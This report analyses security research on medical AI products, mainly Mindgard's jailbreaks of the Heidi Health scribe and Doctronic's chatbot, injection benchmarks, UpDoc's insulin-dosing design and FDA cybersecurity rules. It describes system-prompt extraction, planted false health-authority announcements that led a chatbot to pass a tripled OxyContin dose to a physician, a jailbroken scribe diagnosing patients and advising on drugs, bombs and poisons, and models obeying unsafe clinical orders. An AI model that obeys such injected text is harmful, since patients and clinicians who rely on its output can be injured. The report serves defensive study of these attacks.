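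Heidi's system prompt forbids it to suggest a diagnosis, tests or treatment. Mindgard reports in *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* (18 March 2026) that it removed this restriction using only typed input. The tester got the model to disclose its system prompt and then follow a more permissive version.

Mindgard tested the scribe on an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who thought she had a stomach bug. She also had diabetes, high blood pressure, breathlessness on stairs and a father who had died of a heart attack, so a doctor would want to rule out heart trouble. Heidi refused to diagnose her before the jailbreak but gave a diagnosis afterwards. The jailbroken scribe also explained how a doctor might steal a patient's identity, and gave advice on making methamphetamine and bombs and on killing people with poison.

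The diagnosis is the most medically important result, because a doctor might be tempted to ask for one during ordinary work. Mindgard describes a single case, gives no success rate and doesn't assess whether the diagnosis was right. The test shows that a user could remove the restriction, but not how dangerous the resulting advice would be.

Heidi Health's head of security, Seb Welsh, told the Otago Daily Times that "nothing" could happen to users. He said a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the answer. He called this a known property of language models and accused Mindgard of overclaiming, because the test exposed no patient data and harmed no system or user.

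Welsh also said that his team had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard got in touch. Mindgard ran its test on 3 February and contacted the company on 19 February. Heidi Health first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited reports, but its security team asked for the details the same day. When Mindgard sent them on 23 February, the team answered that new safeguards already blocked the attack. Mindgard confirmed on 1 March that the attack no longer worked, but by then it could not establish when the company had fixed the problem.

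### What the health authorities did

Sonny Taite, Health New Zealand's director of digital innovation and AI, called the jailbreak a "minor issue" contained within the test session. He said that it had not touched patient information or the health service's systems, and that the safeguards had worked. He has a good case on the first point, since Mindgard doesn't claim to have reached real records, but at least one safeguard, the rule against diagnosis, failed.

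Mindgard says New Zealand's approval process took eight to ten months and did not address these weaknesses. It recommends that health services also hire people to attack a product before a national rollout. Mindgard would profit from that advice, but the advice is reasonable because its tester found the problem on the first day.

In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices, was already reviewing AI scribes. It surveyed about 100 suppliers, 40 of which responded, and then examined the 12 most widely used products. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*, the TGA found that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and two needed more information. Heidi Health was among the suppliers, but Information Age does not report which group its product fell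 into.

The TGA has since moved from review to enforcement. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Tracey Duffy, a TGA division head, said the agency would act against suppliers whose scribes operated as medical devices without approval. She said the review had taken 12 months, so it must have begun before Mindgard's test in February. Neither report connects the outcome to the jailbreak.

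Mindgard argues that a scribe that can diagnose after a jailbreak could always diagnose, and that health authorities have probably misclassified Heidi. By that reasoning, almost every general chatbot would be a medical device. In the United States, whether a documentation assistant is a device depends largely on the maker's intended use, and an answer obtained by a jailbreak would be weak evidence of that intent. Advertised features are much better evidence. Under guidance from Australia's TGA, a scribe is likely to become a device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations.

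### Doctronic's public chatbot

Doctronic runs a telehealth clinic with its own physicians in all 50 US states. Before a video appointment, the patient must talk to the company's chatbot, which writes a summary for the physician.

Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot on 9 January 2026 and published *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* on 3 March. Mindgard obtained about 60 pages of the chatbot's internal instructions, then got the model to accept false announcements from invented health authorities. The chatbot then recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and falsely claimed that regulators had suspended Covid-19 vaccines.

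The most worrying result involved OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone. One false announcement gave the standard starting dose as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, triple the typical level for most adults according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The tester then posed as a man with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose. The chatbot put the tripled dose in its summary for the physician, where it looked like the software's own recommendation. Mindgard did not request a prescription, so the test doesn't show whether a physician would have accepted the dose.

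Doctronic was slower to engage than Heidi Health. An employee replied to Mindgard's report on 23 January and passed it to colleagues, but an automated message closed the support ticket two days later. Mindgard wrote again that the problem remained, and another automated message closed the ticket. Mindgard had not confirmed a fix by the time it published. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and does its own adversarial testing.

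### The prescribing path in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents the pilot as a way to relieve clinics of repetitive administrative work. Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the prescribing system, so headlines about a hacked prescribing bot were misleading. The table compares the two systems, using reports from MedCity News and Axios and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

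| | Public chatbot (tested) | Utah renewal service (not tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Medical advice and a summary for a physician | A renewal sent to a pharmacy |
| Source of the drug and dose | The conversation, in Mindgard's test | An existing prescription, confirmed in a database |
| Limits on drugs | The text can mention any drug, but Doctronic says it never prescribes controlled ones | A list of 190 drugs, with no controlled drugs, new prescriptions or dose changes |
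| Physician's part | Decides whether to prescribe | Reviewed every order as of July 2026 |

Doctronic also says that the Utah service checks doses and drug interactions against outside databases and refers unusual behaviour to a physician. If so, the separation between the chatbot and the prescribing software is strong, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting false information. Software that can only renew an existing dose can't triple it, whatever the model writes. Pavelle told MedCity News that a researcher might get the chatbot to say that a prescription will be changed, but that the chatbot could not make the rest of the software issue the changed prescription.

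Most of this description comes from the company. Utah's AI office agrees that Mindgard's findings do not reflect the system used in the pilot. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Neither MedCity News nor Axios reports an independent security test of the Utah service.

The Utah service still relies partly on what patients type. According to the Associated Press, the chatbot asks about their medical history and transfers them to a doctor if a request needs more attention. A database can confirm that someone has a prescription, but it may not show that the drug has since made them dizzy. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider, so presumably it did not require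 this at the time. A patient could get an unsuitable renewal by manipulating the model or just by lying to it, though human doctors often have to take a patient's word too.

Physician review is therefore an important second check, although the physicians work for Doctronic. In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot because of the danger of side effects and drug interactions. State officials refused, partly because physicians were still involved in every decision, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI* (2026). That reason will no longer apply once Doctronic switches to fully automated renewals, which it expects to do soon. Doctronic's executives regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the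 FDA's permission.

### When users mislead their own sessions

Welsh and Pavelle defend their products on similar grounds. They say the user has to mislead the model on purpose, other users are unaffected, and any language model can be misled this way. Whether the weakness is harmless depends on who relies on the model's answer.

Their argument is mostly right for a doctor using Heidi. The doctor can already open the patient's record, write any diagnosis in it and ask a general chatbot for a second opinion, so the jailbreak gives no new access. Mindgard replies that doctors may trust a scribe more than ChatGPT because their hospital approved it, and that a tired doctor will use whatever is already open with the patient's details in it. The point about convenience is sound. The point about trust is less convincing, because a doctor who has just jailbroken the scribe has little reason to think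 the hospital approved its answers.

Still, Welsh was talking about harm to users, and the patient isn't a user of Heidi. A wrong diagnosis would harm the patient, who had no part in the jailbreak and probably wouldn't know about it. A hospital would have good reason to forbid this sort of misuse and monitor for it, even if it agreed with Welsh that no outsider could exploit the jailbreak.

The argument is much weaker when the user is a patient seeking a drug. In Doctronic's public service, the patient misleads the chatbot to mislead the physician who reads its summary. Doctors allow for the possibility that a patient is lying, but they have less reason to doubt a dose recommended by their employer's software. Doctronic claims that its treatment plans match those of board-certified clinicians 99.2 percent of the time, which may make a physician less careful. The physician may also have little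 time to check, because doctors are available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, according to the chatbot's instructions.

OxyContin was a poor example of this danger. Doctronic says it never prescribes controlled drugs, and Mindgard says US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. Mindgard claims the same attack works with any medication, but the only altered dose it reports is for OxyContin. Pavelle doubted there was much of a black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs typical of the Utah list. He is probably right, but people also mislead doctors to get drugs for their own use, such as antibiotics for a cold.

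Mindgard also found that Doctronic stored the altered summary and added it to the model's instructions in later chats as medical history, so the false dose reappeared without a new attack. Deleting the original chat could leave the summary in place. If Mindgard's account is accurate, Pavelle was wrong to describe the test as a single-session effect, though he was right that it did not change the system for other users. Mindgard suggests that someone could also prepare a conversation for another member of the household, who would not know that it contained false guidance.

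A scribe's note usually has more readers, because other staff consult the hospital record. If a doctor approved a note containing a false statement, the next doctor would have no reason to suspect a jailbreak, and the statement could spread through the record as a false allergy can. Careful checking would help, but the University of Otago reports that many respondents to a New Zealand survey said it reduced, and sometimes eliminated, the time a scribe saved. Mindgard did not show false text passing from Heidi into a real record.

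It also tested only what a clinician could type. The redacted system prompt that Mindgard published has places for both the consultation transcript and the doctor's request. In principle, a patient or relative could therefore inject an instruction by saying it aloud, and so mislead a doctor who had not tampered with anything. Mindgard did not try this, so it is unclear whether it would work.

Heidi Health has raised US$340 million to turn its note-writing scribe into a "care partner" that suggests clinical decisions and takes "supervised action", according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status*. Part of Welsh's defence was that a user must choose to act on whatever the model returns. That would be less reassuring if the software prepared the action and a busy doctor only had to approve it.

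## The UpDoc insulin software, and defences that limit what an injected instruction can do

Doctronic's main defence of its Utah service is that the renewal software can't triple a dose, whatever the chatbot writes. Most other defences against prompt injection try to make the model notice and refuse bad instructions. UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, resembles the Utah service in limiting what an injected instruction can do. FDA has cleared UpDoc, so public documents describe how its parts fit together.

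### Making the model refuse

A developer can add a warning to the prompt, filter the input, train the model on examples of attacks, or have a second model check the answer. Researchers tried all four defences in the attack studies described earlier, with mixed results. For example, an ethical reminder helped one of four models with the cancer images, and a filter rejected only two of 20 commands in patients' free-text fields.

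The largest test of a warning prompt comes from Mount Sinai. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (*Communications Medicine*, September 2026), Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 601 short cases and asked them to choose one of four actions, two harmful and two safe. The researchers developed 501 cases from 50 invented templates and based the other 100 on real discharge recommendations from the MIMIC database. In one of the MIMIC-based cases, the chart recommends blood tests within a week, but someone then asks the model to skip them to reduce workload.

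The researchers also tested the models under pressure. In some runs a senior doctor gave a direct order or promised to take the blame, and in others the prompt described a crowded ward. A control version had no added pressure. They then repeated the runs with a short safety reminder to verify doubtful instructions, choose the less risky action or refer the problem to someone else.

| Cases | Harmful choices, no reminder | Harmful choices, with reminder |
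|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| From real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, according to Market Business News. Five sixths of the cases were invented, and the overall rates depend heavily on that mix. With equal numbers of invented and real cases, the rates would have been about 29 percent without the reminder and 16 percent with it.

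Pressure had less effect than the paper's title suggests. In counts published with an earlier version, Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the rate of harmful choices in the invented cases was 9.6 percent with no added pressure and no reminder. An order from a senior doctor raised it only to 11.5 percent. Most of the harmful choices therefore came from the unsafe request already in the case.

The reminder probably looks more effective in this experiment than it would be in a product. It came after the pressure and immediately before the list of actions, whereas a developer's warning usually comes before anything an attacker has planted. It also recommended verification and referral, which were often among the listed actions, but a program that writes free text has no such list. Refusing or referring was never wrong, so a model that always did so would have scored perfectly. The experiment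 therefore can't show how often a reminder would make a model reject a legitimate order.

The model's choice also varied in about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, sometimes between safe and harmful. Sources disagree about which models the results cover. The preprint's abstract lists proprietary, open-source and medically tuned models, but Market Business News describes them all as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Market Business News also reports that the researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not offer it as an estimate of risk in working products.

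### Injection rates for the models of 2026

Newer models resist planted commands much better than the models tested in most of the medical studies. AI companies publish some of the evidence in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the test, designed by the security firm Gray Swan, an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 15 attempts.

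| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published this comparison with its rivals, so independent confirmation would be welcome. A device maker that chose GPT-5.6 Luna over GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps to save money, would more than double the attack success rate.

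A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38 percent of the time (1 − 0.969^15). The measured rate was only 20 percent, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts mostly succeed where the model was already weak. A manufacturer can't tell from the average whether its own product is one of the easier targets.

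Results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show how large these differences can be. According to VentureBeat, the attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Opus 5 did far better in the related setting of web browsing, where no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios.

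TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Referral letters and old notes are outside content, so the higher failure rates are the relevant ones for a program that reads them. Some model makers publish few test results that device companies can use. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models and that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks.

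These defences do little against false facts, such as a planted allergy or blood sugar reading. Every type of defence that relies on the model or a filter to recognise an attack has failed at times against attackers who adapted to it.

### Why the NCSC expects the problem to remain

In a December 2025 article comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers will ever completely eliminate prompt injection. AppSec Adventures' *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025) summarises his recommendations. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone else. In his view, if developers can't prevent a model from being tricked, they should limit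 what it can do, particularly while it processes text from untrusted sources. The NCSC also recommends marking untrusted text and monitoring the system, but treats some risk as permanent.

The falling success rates don't refute this, because the 2 percent for Opus 5 applies only to one collection of attacks, and a new attack might succeed more often. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier accepts that prevention is impossible in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases.

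Both views can be right, and a device maker's decision depends on what one successful attack could do. A 2 percent success rate might be tolerable if the worst result is an oddly worded appointment reminder, but it would be hard to accept if one success could double a patient's insulin dose.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the data and permissions its task requires. A model that drafts X-ray reports needs to read one patient's file, but it doesn't need to send email or open other patients' files. Without those permissions, it can't do either, even if a planted command tells it to. In Kearns's experiment, this approach blocked most misuse of tools but hardly any of the false diagnoses planted through free-text fields.

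Developers can also separate the model that reads untrusted text from the software that acts on it. The model might extract a blood sugar value from a patient's message and pass it to an ordinary program, which never sees the message. Microsoft's FIDES applies a related idea to AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and applies a fixed rule to restrict what untrusted data can influence, so persuasive wording can't change the decision.

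This separation works only if the reading model can't pass the attacker's sentence along. Developers therefore restrict its output to a fixed format, such as a whole number, a unit and a time, and the receiving program rejects anything else. Even an attacker who completely controls the reading model can then send a false number but not an instruction. The format has to be narrow, because a single field for "other comments" would let instructions through again if another language model read it.

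Human confirmation is useful when the person knows the right answer and can see what the software is about to do. A patient whose glucose meter reads 112 can easily check whether the app has recorded the same number. But if the language model writes the confirmation message, an injected instruction could make it show 112 while recording 312. Ordinary software should display the stored value instead. Frequent confirmation requests encourage people to tap "yes" without reading, so confirmation is best kept for entries that would change treatment.

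Ordinary checks can also compare patient identities. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites research by Klang and colleagues in which six language models made 1.2 million calls to health-record tools and frequently failed to detect mismatched patients. A conventional program can easily compare two patient numbers, so there is little reason to leave that check to a model.

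### How UpDoc divides the work

Many people with type 2 diabetes start insulin at a low dose and adjust it over several weeks, a process called titration. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, unconsciousness or death.

A clinician sets up UpDoc through a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient uses a phone app to report blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken. According to the company's summary, published with the clearance letter from FDA (2025), patients can type these into a form, write them in a chat or say them aloud. Blood sugar readings can also come from a connected glucose meter or continuous monitor.

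On the company's servers, a "Conversation Service" talks to the patient and a separate "Clinical Service" handles the treatment plan. The app's instructions come only from the protocol the clinician defined. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. It says the language model handles only the conversation.

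In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reconstructed the probable path of the data through UpDoc's software. It thinks the language model turns the patient's words into structured facts, other software checks them, and the clinician's rule then determines the result. This fits one of UpDoc's patents, in which a language model collects glucose and medication records and an algorithm evaluates them. Innolitics acknowledges that a patent doesn't prove the finished product works the same way.

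The company's summary describes several safeguards that would limit the damage from bad input. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20 percent, though the clinician can set a different limit. The dose can increase only once every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can decrease daily, but repeated decreases prompt a clinician to review the case. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

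### A falsified reading in a worked example

The rule below is invented for illustration and is not UpDoc's own or medical advice. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin once a day. The clinician wants a blood sugar of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) before breakfast, a range that UpDoc's summary also gives as an example, and allows at most 40 units. Every three days the software averages the last three morning readings and calculates

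next dose = the smaller of 40 and current dose × (1 + *c*)

The software rounds down to a whole unit. The value of *c* is −0.2 if the average is below 80, 0 if it is from 80 to 130, 0.1 if it is above 130 and up to 180, and 0.2 if it is above 180. If any single reading is below 70, an emergency rule lowers the dose by 20 percent and the software tells the patient to eat something sweet.

| What happens | Readings used (mg/dL) | Average | Next dose |
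|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 118, 124, 112 | 118 | 20 units |
| Injected command to set the dose to 60 units | 118, 124, 112 | 118 | 20 units |
| Model records 112 as 312 | 118, 124, 312 | 185 | 24 units |
| Model records 112 as 1,120 | Range check rejects the last reading | None | No change until the patient confirms a reading |
| Patient has low blood sugar, no attack | 118, 124, 62 | Not used | 16 units, and advice to eat |
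| Model records 62 as 162 | 118, 124, 162 | 135 | 22 units, with no advice to eat |

The command to set the dose to 60 units fails because the conversation model cannot send a dose or change the rule. The model can still send a false blood sugar reading, and recording 112 as 312 raises the dose by a fifth for someone whose blood sugar was on target.

Repeating the attack would raise the dose from 20 units to 24, 28, 33 and then 39. The fourth increase would come nine days after the first with adjustments every three days, or 30 days after it with adjustments every ten. The 20 percent limit slows the rise and the clinician's maximum of 40 units stops it, so a generous maximum would weaken the protection. The patient might notice symptoms of low blood sugar long before the fourth increase, but the app would need to receive those reports accurately, which is a good reason to provide a symptom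 button that doesn't depend on the language model.

Recording 62 as 162 is more dangerous because the patient needs sugar and less insulin, but gets a higher dose and no warning. A range check that accepts only values from 20 to 600 would reject 1,120 but allow 162 and 312. After two readings near 120, a check for sudden jumps might flag 312 but miss 162, which is an ordinary morning value for someone with diabetes.

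A reading sent from the meter to the dosing software without passing through the language model would prevent both errors. The software could also compare that reading with what the patient said and stop if the two disagreed. FDA's documents don't specify how device readings travel inside UpDoc. Connected meters are optional and patients can always enter readings themselves, so an attacker might be able to avoid this check through manual entry. A meter can also be wrong, or the reading may come from a relative who used it.

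A patient who wants a different dose doesn't need prompt injection, because he can type a false reading into the form, as could anyone else with access to his phone. Injection becomes more useful if the conversation model also reads text from outsiders, such as notes in the patient's health record. The cleared device's listed inputs are much narrower than this, which is one of its best protections. Innolitics reports that the wider commercial product connects to hospital record systems, so it would be worth knowing whether the model reads any free text from them.

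Ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger concern than attacks. Speech software could transcribe a patient's "um, sixty-two" as "one sixty-two", which would change the dose exactly as in the last row of the table. Innolitics also thinks the main question about such a system is whether the model extracts and passes on the right facts, since it isn't supposed to invent a dose. The confirmations and meter readings would help against both errors and attacks, so they are easier to justify than a defence against attackers alone.

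The message that gives the patient the dose also needs protection. If the Clinical Service calculates 20 units but a language model writes the message, an injected instruction might make the model tell the patient to take 60. The patient would then be given the wrong dose even though all the limits on the calculation had worked. The safest design uses ordinary software to display the number, without passing it through the language model. According to the company's summary, UpDoc's patients can receive their instructions in the conversation, but the summary does not explain how the product composes those messages.

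### What FDA published about UpDoc's security

FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the software 85 days later, on 23 December, under the number K253281. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared its product with d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator in which patients enter readings on a keypad. FDA classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, a category it regulates under an old rule for calculators that predict lung function.

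FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model or prompt injection. It names the Conversation Service once, and its only line on security says the company submitted cybersecurity considerations "appropriate for the device's connectivity and data handling capabilities". The company's summary reports cybersecurity testing under FDA's guidance, also without details. It treats voice and chat as new ways to enter data and doesn't name the technology behind them.

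The confidential application may well contain injection tests, but other manufacturers can't learn from these short summaries what tests FDA expected or what results it accepted. The company reported no clinical testing to support clearance, though it did test whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. Innolitics traces the product to a voice-based system for adjusting insulin, a forerunner tested in an earlier Stanford randomised trial.

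FDA also approved a plan for future changes that would not need a new application. UpDoc may add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, new insulins and new ways to enter data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged, so the company couldn't use this plan to have a language model calculate doses. The listed changes do not include replacing the conversation model, which matters because a new model could misread patients more often or resist injection less well even if the dosing software passed every test.

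### Whether FDA has authorised a language-model device

UpDoc (2026) announced on 25 June that FDA had cleared the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics wasn't sure at the time whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one. The law firm Steptoe connects it to the December clearance, as does McGuireWoods, another law firm, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, which attributes the word "first" to UpDoc.

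The US health department, of which FDA is part, gave a different answer in September 2026. Its spokesperson, Grace Davis Jamison, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorised one that used generative AI. Large language models are a form of generative AI, so the two statements conflict if taken literally.

The department may count a device as generative only when the generated text performs the medical function. UpDoc's model collects information while a conventional program calculates the dose, so the device might not qualify. FDA's published description of the product as a dose calculator with a chat interface would fit this reading. Alternatively, the cleared version may not have contained a large language model, or the department may have overlooked it. UpDoc had spoken publicly about such models since 2024, when, according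 to Innolitics, Healthcare IT News reported that UpDoc's technology used several, including GPT-4. Neither the department nor FDA has publicly explained the discrepancy.

The first explanation seems the most likely. If it is correct, a cleared device can include a language model without FDA counting it as a generative device, so the count is a poor guide to how many cleared products face prompt injection. UpDoc is the only cleared device identified here whose maker says it uses a patient-facing language model, and whether it is a generative device is still disputed.

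Other products are at earlier stages or outside the usual review. FDA has given breakthrough designation to software from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports, and to a Modella AI tool for pathology images and clinical data. The designation offers closer contact with the agency during development but isn't permission to sell. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real patients while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said this did not require a submission to FDA.

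UpDoc's design would be hard to copy in products that draft radiology reports. A clinician can write an insulin rule in advance, and an older calculator already used such rules, but no comparable rule turns a chest X-ray into a report. Innolitics expects that software making open-ended diagnoses might need FDA's De Novo route, for new types of device with no suitable predecessor. Restricting such a model to a checklist of findings would stop it from writing arbitrary text, but an injected instruction could still make it mark "no collapsed lung".

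## Section 524B and FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance

FDA published only one line about UpDoc's cybersecurity, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies to send the agency far more when they apply to sell an internet-connected device. Congress added the section in December 2022, and it doesn't mention AI. FDA's 60-page guidance on how to comply, last revised in February 2026, doesn't mention prompt injection or model weights. Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves how several of the rules apply to a language model.

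### What counts as a cyber device

Section 524B covers "cyber devices", as defined in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. A cyber device must include software that its sponsor, the company applying to FDA, has validated, installed or authorised. It must also be able to connect to the internet and have technological features, likewise validated, installed or authorised by the sponsor, that "could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats".

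Suppose the chest X-ray drafter runs on a hospital's computers and sends each study to a model in a supplier's data centre. The drafter meets the first part because its software is itself the device. It meets the second because FDA's February guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), lists a connection to a cloud provider as an ability to connect to the internet. It meets the third whether or not prompt injection counts as a cybersecurity threat, because its login page and its link to the supplier could both have ordinary security flaws.

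If the model ran on a computer inside the hospital, the device would probably still count as able to connect to the internet. FDA counts any means of connecting, intended or not, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a USB port that a technician uses for servicing. It reasons that if a device can connect to the internet, someone may connect it.

The duties begin when a company applies to market the device. They cover the 510(k) route that UpDoc used, De Novo requests, premarket approval and two rarer routes. They do not cover applications to run a clinical trial, though FDA recommends that these include a shorter set of security documents and that the patient's consent form mention cybersecurity risks. Section 524B likewise seems not to apply to Limbic's AI voice agent while the TEMPO pilot exempts it from premarket authorisation, though the pilot may have its own security conditions.

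### Software that is not a device

Section 524B can't apply to software that isn't a device. In 2016 Congress removed some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, gives the agency's current interpretation of that exemption and replaces a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

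Software must meet four criteria to qualify, as the law firms Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and Haynes Boone, in *A new era for clinical decision support software* (2026), explain. All four concern what the maker intends the software to do:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
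- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports healthcare professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The table applies these criteria to some of the products and designs discussed. Only UpDoc's status comes from an FDA decision, and the others are inferred.

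| Software | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray report drafter | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Program that reads notes and suggests treatments to a doctor, showing the passages it used | Possibly exempt | It can meet all four criteria |
| The same program with no explanation of its suggestions | Device | The doctor can't review their basis |
| Chatbot that recommends treatments to patients | Usually a device | Its advice doesn't go to a professional |
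| UpDoc | Device | FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator |

The training provider CITI Program also concludes that decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device. However, software that fails the criteria is a device only if it has a medical purpose. For example, a chatbot that only books appointments fails the third criterion but isn't a device.

A hospital could therefore own two programs that use the same model and process the same notes. A command planted in those notes might affect both programs, even though only one had to go through an FDA security review.

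The exemption also assumes that a doctor can check the software's reasons. If the model writes those reasons, a planted instruction can change them along with the recommendation. A program that displays the original passages is safer, because the doctor may notice a command in the middle of a clinical note. But displaying the passages offers little protection against a false allergy in the record, since the doctor would be shown the false entry. Even so, susceptibility to injection probably wouldn't turn an exempt program into a device, because the criterion depends on the maker's intention.

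### What the manufacturer must do

The maker of a cyber device must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which outside researchers report a weakness to the company and the two sides agree on when to make it public. FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, the sources they will watch and the time they will need to release a patch.

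Section 524B may not have applied to Heidi or Doctronic, but a company that had promised FDA a disclosure process would find it hard to defend handling Mindgard's reports the way those products' makers first did.

The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and its related systems are secure. Under the U.S. Code, it must provide updates and patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular, justified cycle, and for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. FDA's examples of related systems include update servers and connections to hospital networks. They don't include a supplier's model server, but the list is open-ended and the drafter can't work without that server, so a manufacturer would be unwise to leave it out.

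The company must also give FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM), covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. If someone later finds a flaw in one component, the SBOM helps the company identify the devices that contain it. FDA can add requirements by regulation.

A company that omits any of this may not get its device onto the market. The requirements took effect on 29 March 2023, but according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency generally intended not to refuse submissions for such omissions alone if they arrived before 1 October 2023. FDA can also find that a 510(k) device isn't substantially equivalent to its predecessor because of inadequate security. The guidance gives the example of software that relays patient alarms to a nursing station without the encryption needed to stop a newly discovered threat.

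After the device is on sale, violating any requirement about secure processes or patches is a "prohibited act", which can lead to an injunction or prosecution. FDA attaches that consequence only to these requirements, so leaving out the disclosure plan or the SBOM seems to be mainly a reason to reject the submission. Separately, poor security information in the labelling can make a device "misbranded", which is also illegal.

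### The status of the February 2026 guidance

In FDA's guidance, "should" means that something is recommended, not required, so a company may use another method that satisfies the statute. In practice, few companies would ignore the guidance, because FDA also reviews their applications. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises manufacturers to compare their practices with the guidance even though it is non-binding.

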